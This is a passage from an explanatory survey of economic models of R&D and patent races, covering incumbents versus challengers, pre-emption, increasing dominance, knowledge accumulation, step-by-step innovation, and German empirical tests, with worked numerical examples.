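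An incumbent that moves first won't necessarily spend more in an uncertain race either. In Etro's model of a race for a drastic innovation, the first-moving incumbent spent more only when new challengers could enter freely. Gilbert and Newbery's point about the order of moves is therefore a stronger objection to Reinganum's explanation of the disagreement than to her prediction.

More than twenty years after his article with Newbery, Gilbert called uncertain invention the more realistic assumption. Vickers objected to any model in which each firm sets its budget once and for all, whatever the order of moves, because real firms can revise their plans during a race. Reinganum's model probably fits an early search best, when firms work in secret and nobody knows which approach will succeed. Gilbert and Newbery's auction model better describes a late stage, when everyone knows what to build and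 spending mainly affects how soon they finish.

### When the winner can sell the invention

In the auction, the two firms bid the same amount if the winner can sell its patent, as Salant argued. A sale has a stronger effect in the uncertain race because it removes the efficiency effect but leaves the replacement effect.

Suppose the process with a unit cost of 50 would change hands at a price of p. A challenger that wins receives p. The incumbent ends up with the process whether it wins or loses, so losing costs it only the price. Leaving out research costs again, the gains from winning are

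incumbent: (225 + p·y) / (0.1 + x + y)

challenger: (0.1p + p·x) / (0.1 + x + y).

If both firms have the same hazard rate, the terms p·y and p·x are equal, and the speed of the race no longer affects which firm has more to gain. The challenger has more to gain if a year's interest on the sale price is more than 225, which means a price above 2,250. A challenger that could enter the market by itself would not accept less than 4,000, so it has the stronger incentive at any speed of race. If each firm's hazard rate is 0.2 a year and they split the benefit from the sale equally, the challenger gains 2,775 by winning rather than continuing the race, and the incumbent gains 2,300. Without a sale, the incumbent has the larger gain at that rate.

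The result changes if the challenger has no realistic way to enter. A small research company without a factory or a sales force may have no use for the patent except to sell it to the incumbent. The purchase would raise the incumbent's value from 4,000 to 6,250, and an equal split of that increase gives a price of only 1,125. The incumbent then has more to gain from making the discovery itself. According to Gans and Stern, the price also depends on the incumbent's threat to develop an imitation during negotiations. An incumbent may therefore want a capable laboratory even if it expects to buy the invention.

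Gilbert and Newbery answered Salant differently, arguing that if firms can trade patents, they can also trade the means of doing research. An incumbent could then buy a better challenger's resources before the discovery and pre-empt everyone else. Vickers objected that buying one challenger is futile if there are many, and that a laboratory's advantage may come from experience that nobody can buy separately.

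He still thought that Gilbert and Newbery's argument held despite Salant's objection in the great majority of cases. He considered competition authorities very unlikely to allow a sale that preserved a monopoly, and thought incumbents were usually at least as good at research as their challengers. He allowed for exceptions, such as an oil producer trying to develop nuclear energy. Blocking a sale restores the efficiency effect but leaves the replacement effect in place, so in a slow race the challenger would still have more to gain.

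If such sales always went through, successful challengers would never enter the market. Gans and Stern call entry by a start-up "something of an economic puzzle" unless one side has information that a contract can't cover, according to *How Entrepreneurs Affect the Rate and Direction of Inventive Activity*. New firms do enter markets with their own inventions, so some of these negotiations must fail or never begin.

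## Why a firm that gets ahead in research may pull away

In Reinganum's race, an incumbent has existing sales to protect, but no firm can be ahead in the research because past work doesn't improve a firm's chances of success. A firm can get ahead only if some of its progress carries over. Most models allow for this by splitting the project into stages that a firm must complete in order, such as finding a compound that works and then turning it into a drug.

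In many of these models, the leader invests more than the laggard, so the gap between them tends to widen. This pattern is called increasing dominance. In the most extreme cases, the laggard gives up as soon as it falls behind.

### How a tiny lead can end a race

In 1983, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that a very small head start can be decisive even when the discovery depends on luck. In their first model, a firm's hazard rate (its chance of making the discovery at a given moment, if it hasn't already) rises with the time it has spent on research, and no firm can work faster than another. A late starter therefore never catches up in experience, though it may still get lucky and win.

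Suppose developing a drug costs $20 million a year. The first three years are preparation, with no chance of success. After that a firm's hazard rate is 1 a year, so a firm working alone waits another year on average. The prize is $100 million, and the firms don't discount. A firm working alone expects to spend $80 million and make a profit of $20 million. If two firms start together and neither quits, each has an even chance of the prize and expects to spend $70 million, so it expects to lose $20 million.

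If one firm has a month's head start, then after about ten months it has finished enough of its preparation to break even by continuing, even if the laggard never quits. From then on, the laggard can't drive it out. With a month more preparation left than the leader, the laggard would expect to lose about $8 million by continuing, so it would quit at that point. Everything it had spent by then would be wasted, so it does better not to start. The leader can work this out too, so it has no reason to quit during the first ten months.

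If both firms had carried on, the laggard would have won about 46 per cent of the time. A good chance of winning is therefore not enough to keep a firm in the race. Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that a laggard needs some hope of becoming the favourite. They call the result ε-preemption, after the symbol mathematicians use for an arbitrarily small quantity.

The argument holds only if the race is profitable for one firm but not for two, and neither firm can commit in advance to a course of action. If the laggard could commit to continuing whatever happened, the leader might quit instead.

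*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) reached a similar conclusion for firms that can choose their speed. Two players take turns moving towards a finishing line, and each can see how far the other has got. There is no luck, so a player knows exactly how much progress its money will buy.

For example, suppose the prize is worth 10 to each firm. In a single turn, a firm can take one step at a cost of 1, two for 4, three for 9 or four for 16, so each extra step costs more than the last. If we ignore discounting, we can find the outcome by working backwards from the finish.

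A firm three steps from the finish can profitably win in one turn, since the cost of 9 is less than the prize. A firm four steps away would make a loss by doing so. If the leader is three steps away and the laggard is four, the laggard can't win profitably, because the leader will finish on its next turn unless the laggard finishes at once. The laggard therefore quits, and the leader can then take one step at a time for a total cost of 3.

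Now suppose the leader is five steps away, the laggard is six, and it is the laggard's turn. To win, the laggard would have to reach the three-step mark before the leader. Taking three steps at once would cost 9 and the remaining three would cost another 3, for a total of 12, which is more than the prize of 10. If the laggard took only one or two steps, the leader would jump to the three-step mark first. The laggard therefore quits immediately, and the leader finishes one step at a time for a total of 5.

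If both firms are five steps from the finish, the one that moves first pays 4 to get within three steps of it. Its rival then quits, and the leader completes the last three steps for 3. Competition raises the winner's total cost from 5 to 7, and the whole increase comes from the first move. Harris and Vickers found more generally that the winner often behaves as if it had no rival, and that any effect of competition ends after the first stage.

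In this example, a one-step lead does not always decide the race. If the firms are four and five steps away, whichever has the next turn wins. Vickers shows that, under fairly mild conditions, such cases disappear as the turns become shorter. A firm that values the prize more can also win from behind. For example, a firm seven steps away that values the prize at 20 can drive out a rival six steps away that values it at 10.

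### How leapfrogging keeps the laggard in

These results depend on the laggard having no affordable way to take the lead. Fudenberg and colleagues use "leapfrogging" to mean overtaking a rival in accumulated research, not making a lucky discovery while behind. They describe two ways leapfrogging can happen.

One way a laggard can overtake the leader is through luck at an intermediate stage. If a firm must make a preliminary discovery before it can start on the final design, the less experienced firm may make that discovery first and take the lead. A laggard may therefore compete for the preliminary discovery even in a market too small for two firms to stay in to the end. Depending on the costs and the prize, it may quit at the start, stay in until a certain date, or continue until the leader gets too far ahead.

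The other way is secrecy. If firms learn about each other's progress only after a delay, a laggard can catch up before the leader responds. Suppose the leader is one step from a prize of 10 and the laggard is two steps away. In each period, the firms choose their speeds at the same time. One step costs 1 and two steps cost 3. If both finish in the same period, the firm that has gone further wins, and a coin toss settles a tie.

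If the leader were certain to go slowly, the laggard could pay 3 for an even chance of winning 10. If the leader were certain to sprint, the laggard would quit, and the leader would then have no need to sprint. So in equilibrium each firm must be unpredictable. Each sprints 40 per cent of the time, and the laggard otherwise gives up. The laggard wins 12 per cent of races and breaks even on average. A laggard that is two or more steps behind quits at once.

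Halving the delay also halves the gap a laggard can hope to close. As the delay approaches zero, the model returns to near-instant pre-emption, because a leader that sees the laggard start to sprint will match it.

### A two-stage race with uncertain progress

In the staged version of the 1983 model, firms could stay in or quit but couldn't vary their effort. The 1985 model let them vary it but had no uncertainty. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) combined variable effort with uncertainty by adding an intermediate step to Lee and Wilde's race. Each firm pays a running cost, must complete two equally difficult stages and knows at once when its rival finishes one.

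An example illustrates their results. The prize is 1, and a firm that exerts effort u completes its current step at a hazard rate of u. Effort costs u²/2 per unit of time, and the firms don't discount. The marginal cost of effort is therefore u, so a firm raises its effort until u equals what the next success would add to the value of its position.

Start at the end, when both firms need one more step, and let v be the value of the race to each. A firm exerting effort u against a rival exerting the same effort has

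v = (u − u²/2) / 2u = 1/2 − u/4

u = 1 − v.

The solution is u = 2/3 and v = 1/3. Each firm has an even chance of winning the prize, but together they spend a third of its value on research before either wins.

Next suppose the leader needs one step and the laggard needs two. Let x be the leader's effort, y the laggard's, and L and F the values of the race to them. If the leader succeeds, it wins the prize. If the laggard succeeds, the firms are level and the race is worth 1/3 to each. Therefore

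leader: L = (x + y/3 − x²/2) / (x + y), with x = 1 − L

laggard: F = (y/3 − y²/2) / (x + y), with y = 1/3 − F.

Substituting for L and F leaves two equations in the efforts:

x² + 2xy = 4y/3

y² + 2xy = 2x/3.

The solution is x = 0.38 and y = 0.25, with L = 0.62 and F = 0.08.

At the start, both firms need two steps, and the first to complete one becomes the leader. If S is the value of the race to each firm at this stage and u is each firm's effort, then S = (L + F)/2 − u/4 and u = L − S. Solving these gives u = 0.36 and S = 0.26.

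| Position | Effort | Spending rate | Value of the race | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level, two steps left | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 50% |
| Leader, one step left | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.62 | 80% |
| Laggard, two steps left | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 20% |
| Level, one step left | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 50% |

The firm that completes the first step raises its effort slightly, while the other cuts its effort by almost a third. The leader then spends about 2.3 times as much as the laggard. But the laggard stays in the race and has a 40 per cent chance of drawing level before the leader finishes. If it catches up, the leader triples its spending and the laggard spends seven times as much as before.

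Both firms work less hard when one is ahead than when they are level on the last step. The leader's position is already worth 0.62, so winning would add only 0.38, compared with 0.67 when the firms are level. The laggard's next success would only bring it level, in an expensive contest worth 1/3, without winning the prize.

Each firm also eases off in response to the other's lower effort. If the laggard kept its effort at 0.67, the leader would exert 0.49 instead of 0.38. With no discounting, the leader's only reason to hurry is that the laggard might catch up.

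Grossman and Shapiro prove that the leader tries harder whenever each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, with or without discounting. If the two firms tried equally hard, their research costs would be the same, and without discounting the leader's position would be worth exactly half the prize more than the laggard's. The leader would then gain more from its next success than the laggard would from its own, by 1/2 − v. This difference is positive because two firms competing for one prize, and both paying for research, can't each expect to keep half of it.

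### When the laggard quits and the leader slows down

A laggard may still drop out if staying in the race has a fixed cost. Suppose each firm in the example must also pay 0.05 per unit of time to keep its laboratory open. Completing a step would bring the laggard level with the leader on the last step, a position now worth 0.29, but completing a step costs 0.32 on average even at the most economical speed. A firm that falls behind therefore quits. Each firm exerts effort of 0.52 at the start, and the one that completes the first step slows to 0.32 once its rival has quit.

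The leader slows down here because its rival has gone. With discounting, however, a leader closer to the prize gains more from reaching it sooner, which encourages it to speed up. In Grossman and Shapiro's simulations, the leader was more likely to speed up after the laggard quit if the interest rate was high. When the laggard stayed in, the leader usually worked harder than it had at the start. The laggard never worked harder after falling behind in the simulations, though Grossman and Shapiro constructed a separate example in which both firms worked harder once one had fallen behind.

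Increasing dominance therefore describes the leader relative to the laggard. It doesn't imply that a firm spends more after taking the lead, or that total spending rises as the gap grows.

The pattern also appears in races with more stages. The main model in *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) measures position only by the gap between the competitors. The leader makes greater efforts than the laggard, and efforts rise as the gap closes. The same results hold under certain conditions in the paper's second model, which measures position in two dimensions. Vickers had studied early versions of both models in his thesis. In one, which he compared to a tug-of-war, a player wins by getting a fixed number of stages ahead. Once somebody takes the lead, both players' efforts fall sharply, although neither stops, and the leader becomes very likely to win. In the other, the first firm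 to complete a set number of stages wins, and firms work hardest when they are close together and near the finish.

### Why the gap tends to grow

The two-stage example also shows a more general reason why the leader tries harder. If the leader makes the next breakthrough, it gets 1 and the laggard gets nothing. If the laggard makes it, each firm has a position worth 1/3. The leader therefore has 2/3 at stake in the next breakthrough, while the laggard has 1/3. The leader has more at stake because the firms' combined payoff is 1 if the leader wins now but only 2/3 if the laggard catches up, since a close finish would use up a third of the prize in research costs.

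Rasmusen (1989), in *A Theory of Rivalry*, similarly explains that success by the leader reduces the cost of future competition, while success by the laggard increases it. In his model, both firms try equally hard in the last period because there is no future competition to avoid. He abandoned the paper and acknowledges in its appendix a flaw in the proof for races of more than two periods, so the paper is better evidence for the intuition than for a general rule.

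Gilbert and Newbery's efficiency effect depends on the firms' combined profits. Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, apply the same idea to two firms that compete over time and earn profits from their products along the way. They find that the gap between the firms tends to widen or narrow according to which gives them the higher combined payoff. If combined profits are higher when the firms are far apart than when they are level, this joint-profit effect favours the leader.

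In the Cournot market from the earlier examples, suppose the leader's unit cost is 50 and the laggard's is 60, and either could be the next to cut its cost by 10. If the leader does so, it earns 711 and the laggard earns 44. If the laggard does so, the firms are level and earn 278 each. The leader is therefore 433 better off if it makes the cut instead of its rival, and the laggard is 233 better off if it does. The leader's gain is larger by 200 because the firms' combined profits are 200 higher when the leader makes the cut. The leader therefore has more reason to invest.

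The effect can also favour the laggard. Suppose the firms' unit costs are 59 and 60, and they are bidding for a patent on a process with a unit cost of 58, which would put the winner in front. With Cournot competition, the laggard would bid up to 45 and the leader only 37, because combined profits are higher if the less efficient firm gets the new process. If the firms competed on price, the leader would bid up to 80 and the laggard 41. In a model with a series of such patents, Vickers finds that fierce competition in the product market can lead to increasing dominance, while milder competition can lead to action-reaction, the pattern in which the laggard invests more.

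Research costs also affect the combined payoff. Budd and colleagues find that the gap may move towards positions where the firms can relax their efforts. Expectations about effort can become self-fulfilling. In some of their simulations, the laggard works harder than the leader even though every other effect favours the leader.

Combined payoffs also help explain whether a leader will share its results. In the two-stage example, the leader could license its first-step discovery to the laggard and bring the firms level. The laggard would save the cost of repeating the work, but the contest would then be more expensive. The firms' combined value would fall from 0.70 to 0.67, so no licence fee would leave both better off. Grossman and Shapiro find that licensing is more likely to pay when firms discount heavily or when the cost of extra speed rises steeply.

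A leader can pull away even if the two firms have equal budgets and their combined payoffs are the same however far apart they are. In Cabral's *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (2000), each firm chooses which line of research to follow, and two firms on the same line succeed or fail together. A laggard that copies the leader can't close the gap, so it has a reason to try a different line, even a less promising one. Suppose one line succeeds 50 per cent of the time and the other 45 per cent. If the leader takes the better one and the laggard the other, the gap grows by an average of 0.05 steps per attempt. Cabral's main result applies when the leader is already well ahead and the two lines are almost equally promising. He doubts that it extends easily to races with more than two firms.

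### What counts as progress

In *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, Doraszelski (2003) identifies a restrictive assumption behind the results for uncertain staged races. These results assume that a firm's past effort counts only through the stages it has completed, so within a stage its chance of success depends only on its current effort.

In the two-stage example, the laggard therefore stays a full step behind the leader until the moment it succeeds, so the two can't be nearly level. The leader can't build up knowledge during its last step either, so it can't ease off without lowering its chance of success.

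Near-instant pre-emption can happen without this assumption. In the drug example, every month of preparation brings a firm closer to the prize, and the laggard quits because it can't work faster than the leader. The assumption matters more when firms can vary their effort and progress is uncertain. Doraszelski shows that if knowledge also accumulates within a stage, the laggard may be the one that invests more.

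## Why a laggard may invest more and catch up

Doraszelski's model has no stages. Two firms race to make a single discovery, and each builds up a stock of knowledge, z, by doing research. If u is a firm's current effort, its stock grows at the rate u − δz, where δ is the rate at which the firm forgets, for instance because experienced researchers leave. Its hazard rate is

h = λu + γz^ψ.

Here λ measures how much current work raises the chance of a discovery, and γ measures how much past work does. The exponent ψ determines whether each addition to the stock counts as much as the last (ψ = 1), less (ψ < 1) or more (ψ > 1).

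In this formula, past work can lead to a discovery even if the firm has stopped spending. One of Doraszelski's examples is a laboratory that grows cultures of bacteria. The cultures it started last month may produce the discovery this month, whether or not it starts any new ones.

### Why a firm that knows more can ease off

If γ is zero, past work is useless and the model becomes a memoryless race like those of Loury, Lee and Wilde, and Reinganum. No firm can fall behind in these models, so they can't show a laggard catching up.

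If γ is positive, experience affects what a firm spends. Let P be the prize and V the value to the firm of being in the race. When effort costs u²/2, the firm chooses

u = λ(P − V) + ∂V/∂z.

The term λ(P − V) is the reward for trying to succeed immediately. As in Lee and Wilde's model, it depends on the prize minus the value of still being in the race. The term ∂V/∂z is the value of a little more knowledge, which improves the firm's chances later.

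Both terms tend to be smaller for the leader. The leader is more likely to win, so being in the race is already worth more to it, and it gains less by winning now. Extra knowledge also usually improves its prospects less, since they are already good. Doraszelski calls this the pure knowledge effect: as a firm's stock of knowledge grows, it can spend less.

In the last step of the two-stage race, two level firms each chose an effort of 0.67. Suppose one of them has a fixed stock of knowledge that gives it a hazard rate of 0.5 before it makes any further effort. In equilibrium, this leader's effort falls to 0.49 and the laggard's rises to 0.73, so the laggard spends about 2.2 times as much. The leader still wins 58 per cent of the time because its past work keeps adding to its chances at no extra cost.

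In Doraszelski's full model, the firms' knowledge stocks also change during the race. In one of his examples, where ψ = 1, the laggard starts with no knowledge and the leader starts with one and a half times the level both firms would eventually reach. The laggard outspends the leader throughout, and the gap in knowledge shrinks, partly because the leader has more knowledge and so forgets more.

The laggard is less likely to win even though it spends more. It wins 14 per cent of the races that end almost at once, and about 28 per cent when longer races are included. The leader can cut its spending because doing so does little harm to its chances.

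### When the leader still works harder

The result can reverse early in the race if knowledge has increasing returns. Suppose ψ = 2 and γ = 1. Raising the stock from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.03 to a firm's hazard rate, while raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 adds 0.09. The leader therefore gets more from each addition to its stock and may at first spend more than the laggard. As both firms learn, the pure knowledge effect becomes stronger and the laggard eventually spends more. In Doraszelski's main example of this kind, the laggard always spends more once the two stocks together reach about 60 per cent of their long-run total.

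The model's equations have no exact solution, so Doraszelski solved them by computer for 1,458 combinations of assumptions. Where ψ = 1, the laggard spent more at every position he checked. Where ψ = 2, the laggard spent more at every position in only 13 per cent of the combinations, although the gap in knowledge closed from every position in 68 per cent. He discarded about 3 per cent of the combinations because their solutions were too inaccurate. He also disregarded fewer than 1 per cent that contradicted some of his results, because he attributed the contradictions to numerical problems. The result for ψ = 1 therefore held very regularly in the calculations, but he did not prove it.

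A more serious limitation is that the formula adds past work to current work. Doraszelski acknowledges that the leader might have more reason to invest if the two were multiplied, so that knowledge was useless without current effort. In the simple example, suppose the leader's knowledge makes its current effort one and a half times as productive, instead of giving it a hazard rate of 0.5 even with no current effort. The leader's effort is then 0.83 and the laggard's is 0.76, so the leader spends about 17 per cent more.

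Who spends more therefore depends on what the lead consists of. If the leader has many experiments under way, it can wait for the results. If it has better tools or a more skilled team, each extra dollar buys it more progress, so it has a reason to keep spending.

In the model, a firm with enough knowledge of its own spends more when its rival learns more, because the rival may soon finish and the higher spending won't last long. Doraszelski mentions the publicly funded Human Genome Project, which moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 after Celera Genomics challenged it in 1998. A firm with little knowledge spends less when its rival learns more. A laggard can therefore outspend the leader at every moment and still cut its spending as the leader advances.

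### Races without a finish line

In many industries, firms improve their products or processes repeatedly and earn profits along the way, and no single discovery ends the race. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) studies an economy in which every industry has two such firms. Economists call this step-by-step innovation because a laggard must catch up with the leader before overtaking it.

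A firm's spending depends on how much more it would earn after its next success. A firm that is level with its rival can escape close competition by innovating, whereas a laggard that innovates ends up in close competition. Level firms usually try hardest. As Rasmusen points out, a level firm's effort helps it pull ahead and stops its rival from doing so, whereas a leader's effort can only protect its lead and a laggard's can only bring it level.

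In the simplest version of the model, a firm can be at most one step ahead. The leader does no research because it can't extend its lead, so the laggard outspends it by assumption. This version is mainly useful for showing how competition in the product market affects level firms and laggards.

Suppose the leader earns 1 a year and the laggard earns nothing. If two level firms collude, they each earn half the monopoly profit, or 0.5. A level firm would then gain 0.5 a year by pulling ahead, and a laggard would gain the same by drawing level. If level firms instead compete so fiercely on price that neither makes a profit, pulling ahead is worth 1 a year and drawing level brings no immediate profit. The laggard still has some reason to draw level, because it can then try to take the lead.

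Tougher competition therefore encourages research by level firms and discourages it by laggards. The table shows the equilibrium when the interest rate is 10 per cent and a firm pays x²/2 a year for research with a hazard rate of x. The laggard can also draw level by imitation, at no cost, with a hazard rate of 0.4 a year.

| | Collusion: level firms earn 0.5 each | Some competition: 0.3 each | Fierce competition: nothing |
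|---|---|---|---|
| Effort of each level firm | 0.62 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Effort of a laggard | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Share of time the firms are level | 42% | 34% | 26% |
| Advances in the best technology per decade | 5.22 | 5.33 | 5.20 |

As competition gets tougher, the best technology first advances faster and then more slowly, in an inverted U. When competition is weak, the firms are level for much of the time, so the extra effort that competition draws from level firms matters most. When competition is fierce, a firm that pulls ahead tends to stay ahead for longer, because the laggard has little to gain from drawing level. The firms then spend less time level, which is when they innovate most.

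The curve in this example is very shallow, and it disappears if imitation is much easier or harder. Without imitation, the number of advances per decade falls steadily from 4.9 under collusion to 4.3 under fierce competition. With an imitation rate of 1 a year, it rises steadily from 4.9 to 6.2, because imitation keeps bringing the firms level however little the laggard spends. Tough product-market competition therefore raises innovation most where laggards can easily catch up by means other than their own R&D.

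In the fuller versions of their model, Aghion and colleagues find that growth usually keeps rising as competition gets tougher, and only sometimes rises and then falls in an inverted U. In 2005, Aghion and other co-authors published a model that also limits the lead to one step. According to *Innovate to Lead or Innovate to Prevail* (Piazza and Zheng, 2019), the 2005 model explains the inverted U by firms' motive to escape competition.

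When Aghion and colleagues allow longer leads, the laggard's behaviour depends on their assumption that one success brings it level, however far behind it is. If each innovation is small and the firms' products differ somewhat, the leader makes about the same effort whatever its lead, while the laggard's effort rises in proportion to the gap. A laggard three steps behind tries about three times as hard as the leader, and since research costs rise with the square of effort, it spends about nine times as much. If the products are identical and the firms compete on price, the laggard makes almost no effort, because catching up would leave both firms with no profit.

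Knowledge accumulation can reduce a leader's effort in these races too. *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) compares step-by-step innovation with and without it. When firms accumulate knowledge, the leader's effort falls as its lead grows, and the laggard can catch up. Without accumulation, the leader's effort rises with its lead, because getting further ahead helps it avoid future competition.

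### When the leader in research also has sales to protect

The firms in Doraszelski's model compete for a fixed prize and have no other business. In *Dynamic Investment Strategies and Leadership in Product Innovation* (Dawid, Keoula and colleagues, 2020), both firms already sell the same product and are trying to develop a new one that would take some of the old one's customers. Each firm's stock of knowledge affects its hazard rate as in Doraszelski's formula with ψ = 1, and its factories determine how much of the old product it sells. The value of winning depends on how the firms compete afterwards.

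If the firms have equal shares of the old market, the one with less knowledge spends more on research, as in Doraszelski's model. It is still less likely to succeed, because the leader's knowledge more than makes up for its lower spending. The knowledge leader spends more only if its share of the old market is substantially smaller than its rival's.

One reason is a form of Arrow's replacement effect. The new product would lower the price of the old one, which hurts the firm that sells more of the old product. The other reason is that large sales of the old product, by either firm, reduce what customers will pay for the new one. A firm's own factories therefore reduce its incentive to do research for both reasons, while its rival's factories do so mainly by lowering the price it could charge for the new product.

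If the knowledge leader also has a large enough share of the old market, it spends so little on research that the laggard becomes more likely to make the discovery. In one example, a firm starts with twice its rival's factory capacity. The smaller firm is more likely to win if the two have about the same knowledge, but the larger firm is more likely to win if it knows much more, even though it spends less on research.

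A disadvantage in the old market can also help a firm in the race to develop a new product. In a model by Dawid and colleagues, raising one firm's cost of expanding production of the old product leads it to spend more on developing the new one and makes it more likely to launch first. In some cases, the firm can even expect higher total profits than its more efficient rival.

The two models differ on how a firm responds to its rival's progress. In Doraszelski's, a firm with a large stock of knowledge spends more as its rival's stock grows. Dawid and colleagues find that it spends less, because a rival that knows more will soon launch its own version and end the winner's temporary monopoly. They also find that a firm's research spending drops as soon as its rival launches the new product, since the firm can no longer be the only seller. A laggard that spent heavily to be first may therefore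 spend less once it has lost, though it keeps working on its own version.

Dawid and colleagues give the example of Apple and Samsung, which introduced tablet computers in 2010, when each had only about 3 per cent of the laptop market. Hewlett-Packard and Dell, which had 18 and 12 per cent, did not enter the tablet market until 2013, apart from a failed attempt by Hewlett-Packard in 2010. But Hattori-Seiko, a dominant maker of mechanical watches, was the first to sell an analogue quartz watch. The model can produce either outcome, so testing it would require data on each firm's knowledge as well as its market share.

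### Near and distant laggards

A laggard has more reason to compete if it has some chance of taking the lead, as in the staged races that Fudenberg and colleagues studied. In a race without a finish line, that chance depends heavily on the cost of catching up.

Piazza and Zheng assume that innovation costs a laggard more the further behind it is, rather than that one success at the usual cost closes any gap. A laggard one step behind can overtake the leader with a single innovation, at no more than the leader's own cost. A laggard two steps behind gives up because innovation is too expensive. It may need ideas that the leader has patented, or it may not yet have learned enough to use them. They cite James Watt, whose 1769 patent on a separate condenser kept other inventors' improved steam engines off the market for decades.

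The leader then has a special reason to innovate when its rival is close behind, because one more success will put it two steps ahead and remove the threat. After that, neither firm does any research until the gap narrows again, for example because the leader's knowledge gradually spreads. Such an industry can have bursts of intense research and still progress slowly overall. Piazza and Zheng find that research by leaders always lowers average growth in their model, because the time lost after the laggard gives up outweighs the extra research before it.

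A distant laggard may change its method instead of giving up. In Andrews's *Two Ways to the Top*, firms choose between an ordinary line of research and a long shot that could take a laggard past the leader. The laggard switches to the long shot when the gap is large enough. Making the long shot cheaper increases a distant laggard's effort but reduces a near laggard's. The near laggard has less reason to avoid falling far behind, because it could still recover. The leader also gains less from moving far ahead.

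As with Cabral's laggard, an unusual approach may offer the best chance of catching up even if the gap is more likely to grow.

*A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead* (Hörner, 2004) examines an endless race between two firms. As Dawid and colleagues explain, each firm's profit depends on whether it is ahead, but not on how far. A firm far enough ahead invests to make its lead last. A firm that is behind invests to regain the lead and to avoid falling so far back that its rival becomes secure.

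The firms therefore don't necessarily invest most when they are closest together. Widening a lead brings no extra profit immediately, but it gives the leader a margin of safety against later losses. If the leader is only slightly ahead, that margin may be too far off to be worth much, while the laggard could regain the lead with a few successes. Either firm may invest more, depending on the gap.

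Overtaking can also be the normal result when firms compete by cutting costs. Iskhakov, Rust and Schjerning (2015), in *The Dynamics of Bertrand Price Competition with Cost-Reducing Investments*, study two firms that compete on price and can invest to become the cheaper producer while technology improves unpredictably. In almost all versions of their model, the firms overtake each other from time to time, and the price falls each time. A laggard can move ahead without first drawing level, so even a large cost disadvantage need not be permanent.

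### What widens or closes the gap

Spillovers help a laggard catch up without matching the leader's research. Aghion and colleagues find that a little imitation nearly always raises growth, because it brings firms level more often, and level firms try hard to pull ahead. But if a rival can copy every advance almost at once, no firm gains much from making one, and growth falls towards zero.

The gap can also widen if knowledge spreads more slowly. Chen and Ming (2022), in *R&D Heterogeneity and Countercyclical Productivity Dispersion*, attribute this argument to a 2021 paper by Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates. In models of this kind, the rate at which a laggard learns from the leader includes all forms of learning, from reading expired patents to hiring the leader's staff. If that rate falls, leads can last longer even if the leader does no more research than before.

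According to Chen and Ming, a 2019 model by Ernest Liu, Atif Mian and Amir Sufi predicts that when interest rates fall, leaders respond more strongly than laggards because they want to avoid competing with a rival who has caught up. In the model, laggards expect this response and become discouraged. A lower interest rate also favoured the incumbent in Reinganum's race.

Chen and Ming model how two firms respond when their industry's profits suddenly fall. The firms have different research costs, and the one with lower costs is usually ahead. After a small fall in profits, both firms do more research to recover what they have lost. After a very large fall, both do less, because recovery would take too many successes. In simulations of a 20 per cent fall, the low-cost firm increases its effort and the other reduces it, so the gap widens for a time. The laggard cuts back partly because its research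 costs more, and a laggard with equal costs might respond differently.

How the leader's research affects the laggard's productivity also matters. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (Sorokin and Matros, 2026) models a single round of spending, in which the leader is the firm currently spending more. A contest has suppression if extra effort by the leader makes the other firm's effort less effective, and empowerment if it makes the other firm's effort more effective.

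Suppression always occurs in contests where a firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Suppose one firm spends $10 million and its rival spends $20 million. Another $1 million would raise the first firm's chance of winning by about 2.2 percentage points. If the rival spent $30 million, the same $1 million would add only about 1.8 points.

Sorokin and Matros argue that strong patents let one firm's spending suppress the productivity of its rival's research, because the firm that spends more gains exclusive control of the best line of research. When patents are weak and spillovers are large, a firm can build on its rival's discoveries, which makes its own research more productive. If the two firms are identical and know each other's costs, average effort is highest when suppression is moderate. Weakening very strong patents could therefore increase research spending, while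 weakening patents that are already weak could reduce it.

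## What industries and laboratory experiments show

The models' predictions differ because they rest on different assumptions about luck, timing and what a lead consists of, so evidence is needed to show which of them fits a real race. Economists have looked for it in surveys of German manufacturers, in trade publications about disk drives and network equipment, and in laboratories where volunteers race for small cash prizes. Few of the industry studies can observe how much two rivals spend on the same invention at the same time, which is what the models describe. Most use a proxy, such as a firm's research budget or the date it launched a product.

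### Do incumbents or challengers spend more?

One of the most direct tests, *An Empirical Test of the Asymmetric Models on Innovative Activity* (Czarnitzki and Kraft, 2000), uses data on about 3,500 German firms from 1992 to 1995. A survey asked firms why they were innovating, so Czarnitzki and Kraft could identify those that intended to enter a new market, whether or not they succeeded. A study limited to successful entrants would leave out every challenger whose research failed.

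Czarnitzki and Kraft found that challengers invested more in R&D than incumbents. They concluded that Reinganum's race model described these firms better than Gilbert and Newbery's auction model. They used tobit models, which are designed for data with many observations at a limit, such as firms reporting zero R&D spending.

However, the result has at least two possible explanations. A challenger may spend more because it has no existing profits to lose, as Reinganum argued, or because it still has to learn things the incumbent already knows. This kind of survey also compares firms across many markets, so it can't show how much each side spent in any one race.

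The same economists found the opposite ranking for technology that firms buy rather than develop. In Czarnitzki and Kraft's *License Expenditures of Incumbents and Potential Entrants* (2005), incumbents spent more on technology licences than potential entrants did, as the auction model predicts. Only a small proportion of the firms had bought any licences, but the result held across several measures of spending and several groups of firms.

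The two findings may be compatible. A licence gives its buyer a technology that already exists, so the buyer is unlikely to pay and get nothing. Buying a licence therefore resembles an auction much more than uncertain research does, and the models predict that incumbents do best when the outcome is certain.

A third German study, *The Effect of Entry on R&D Investment of Leaders* (Czarnitzki, Etro and Kraft, 2008), also accounts for the threat of entry. It used the 2005 Mannheim Innovation Panel, a survey in which German manufacturers identified their main market, named its leader, and said whether new competitors threatened to enter it. "Leader" here means the leading incumbent, not the firm closest to a discovery.

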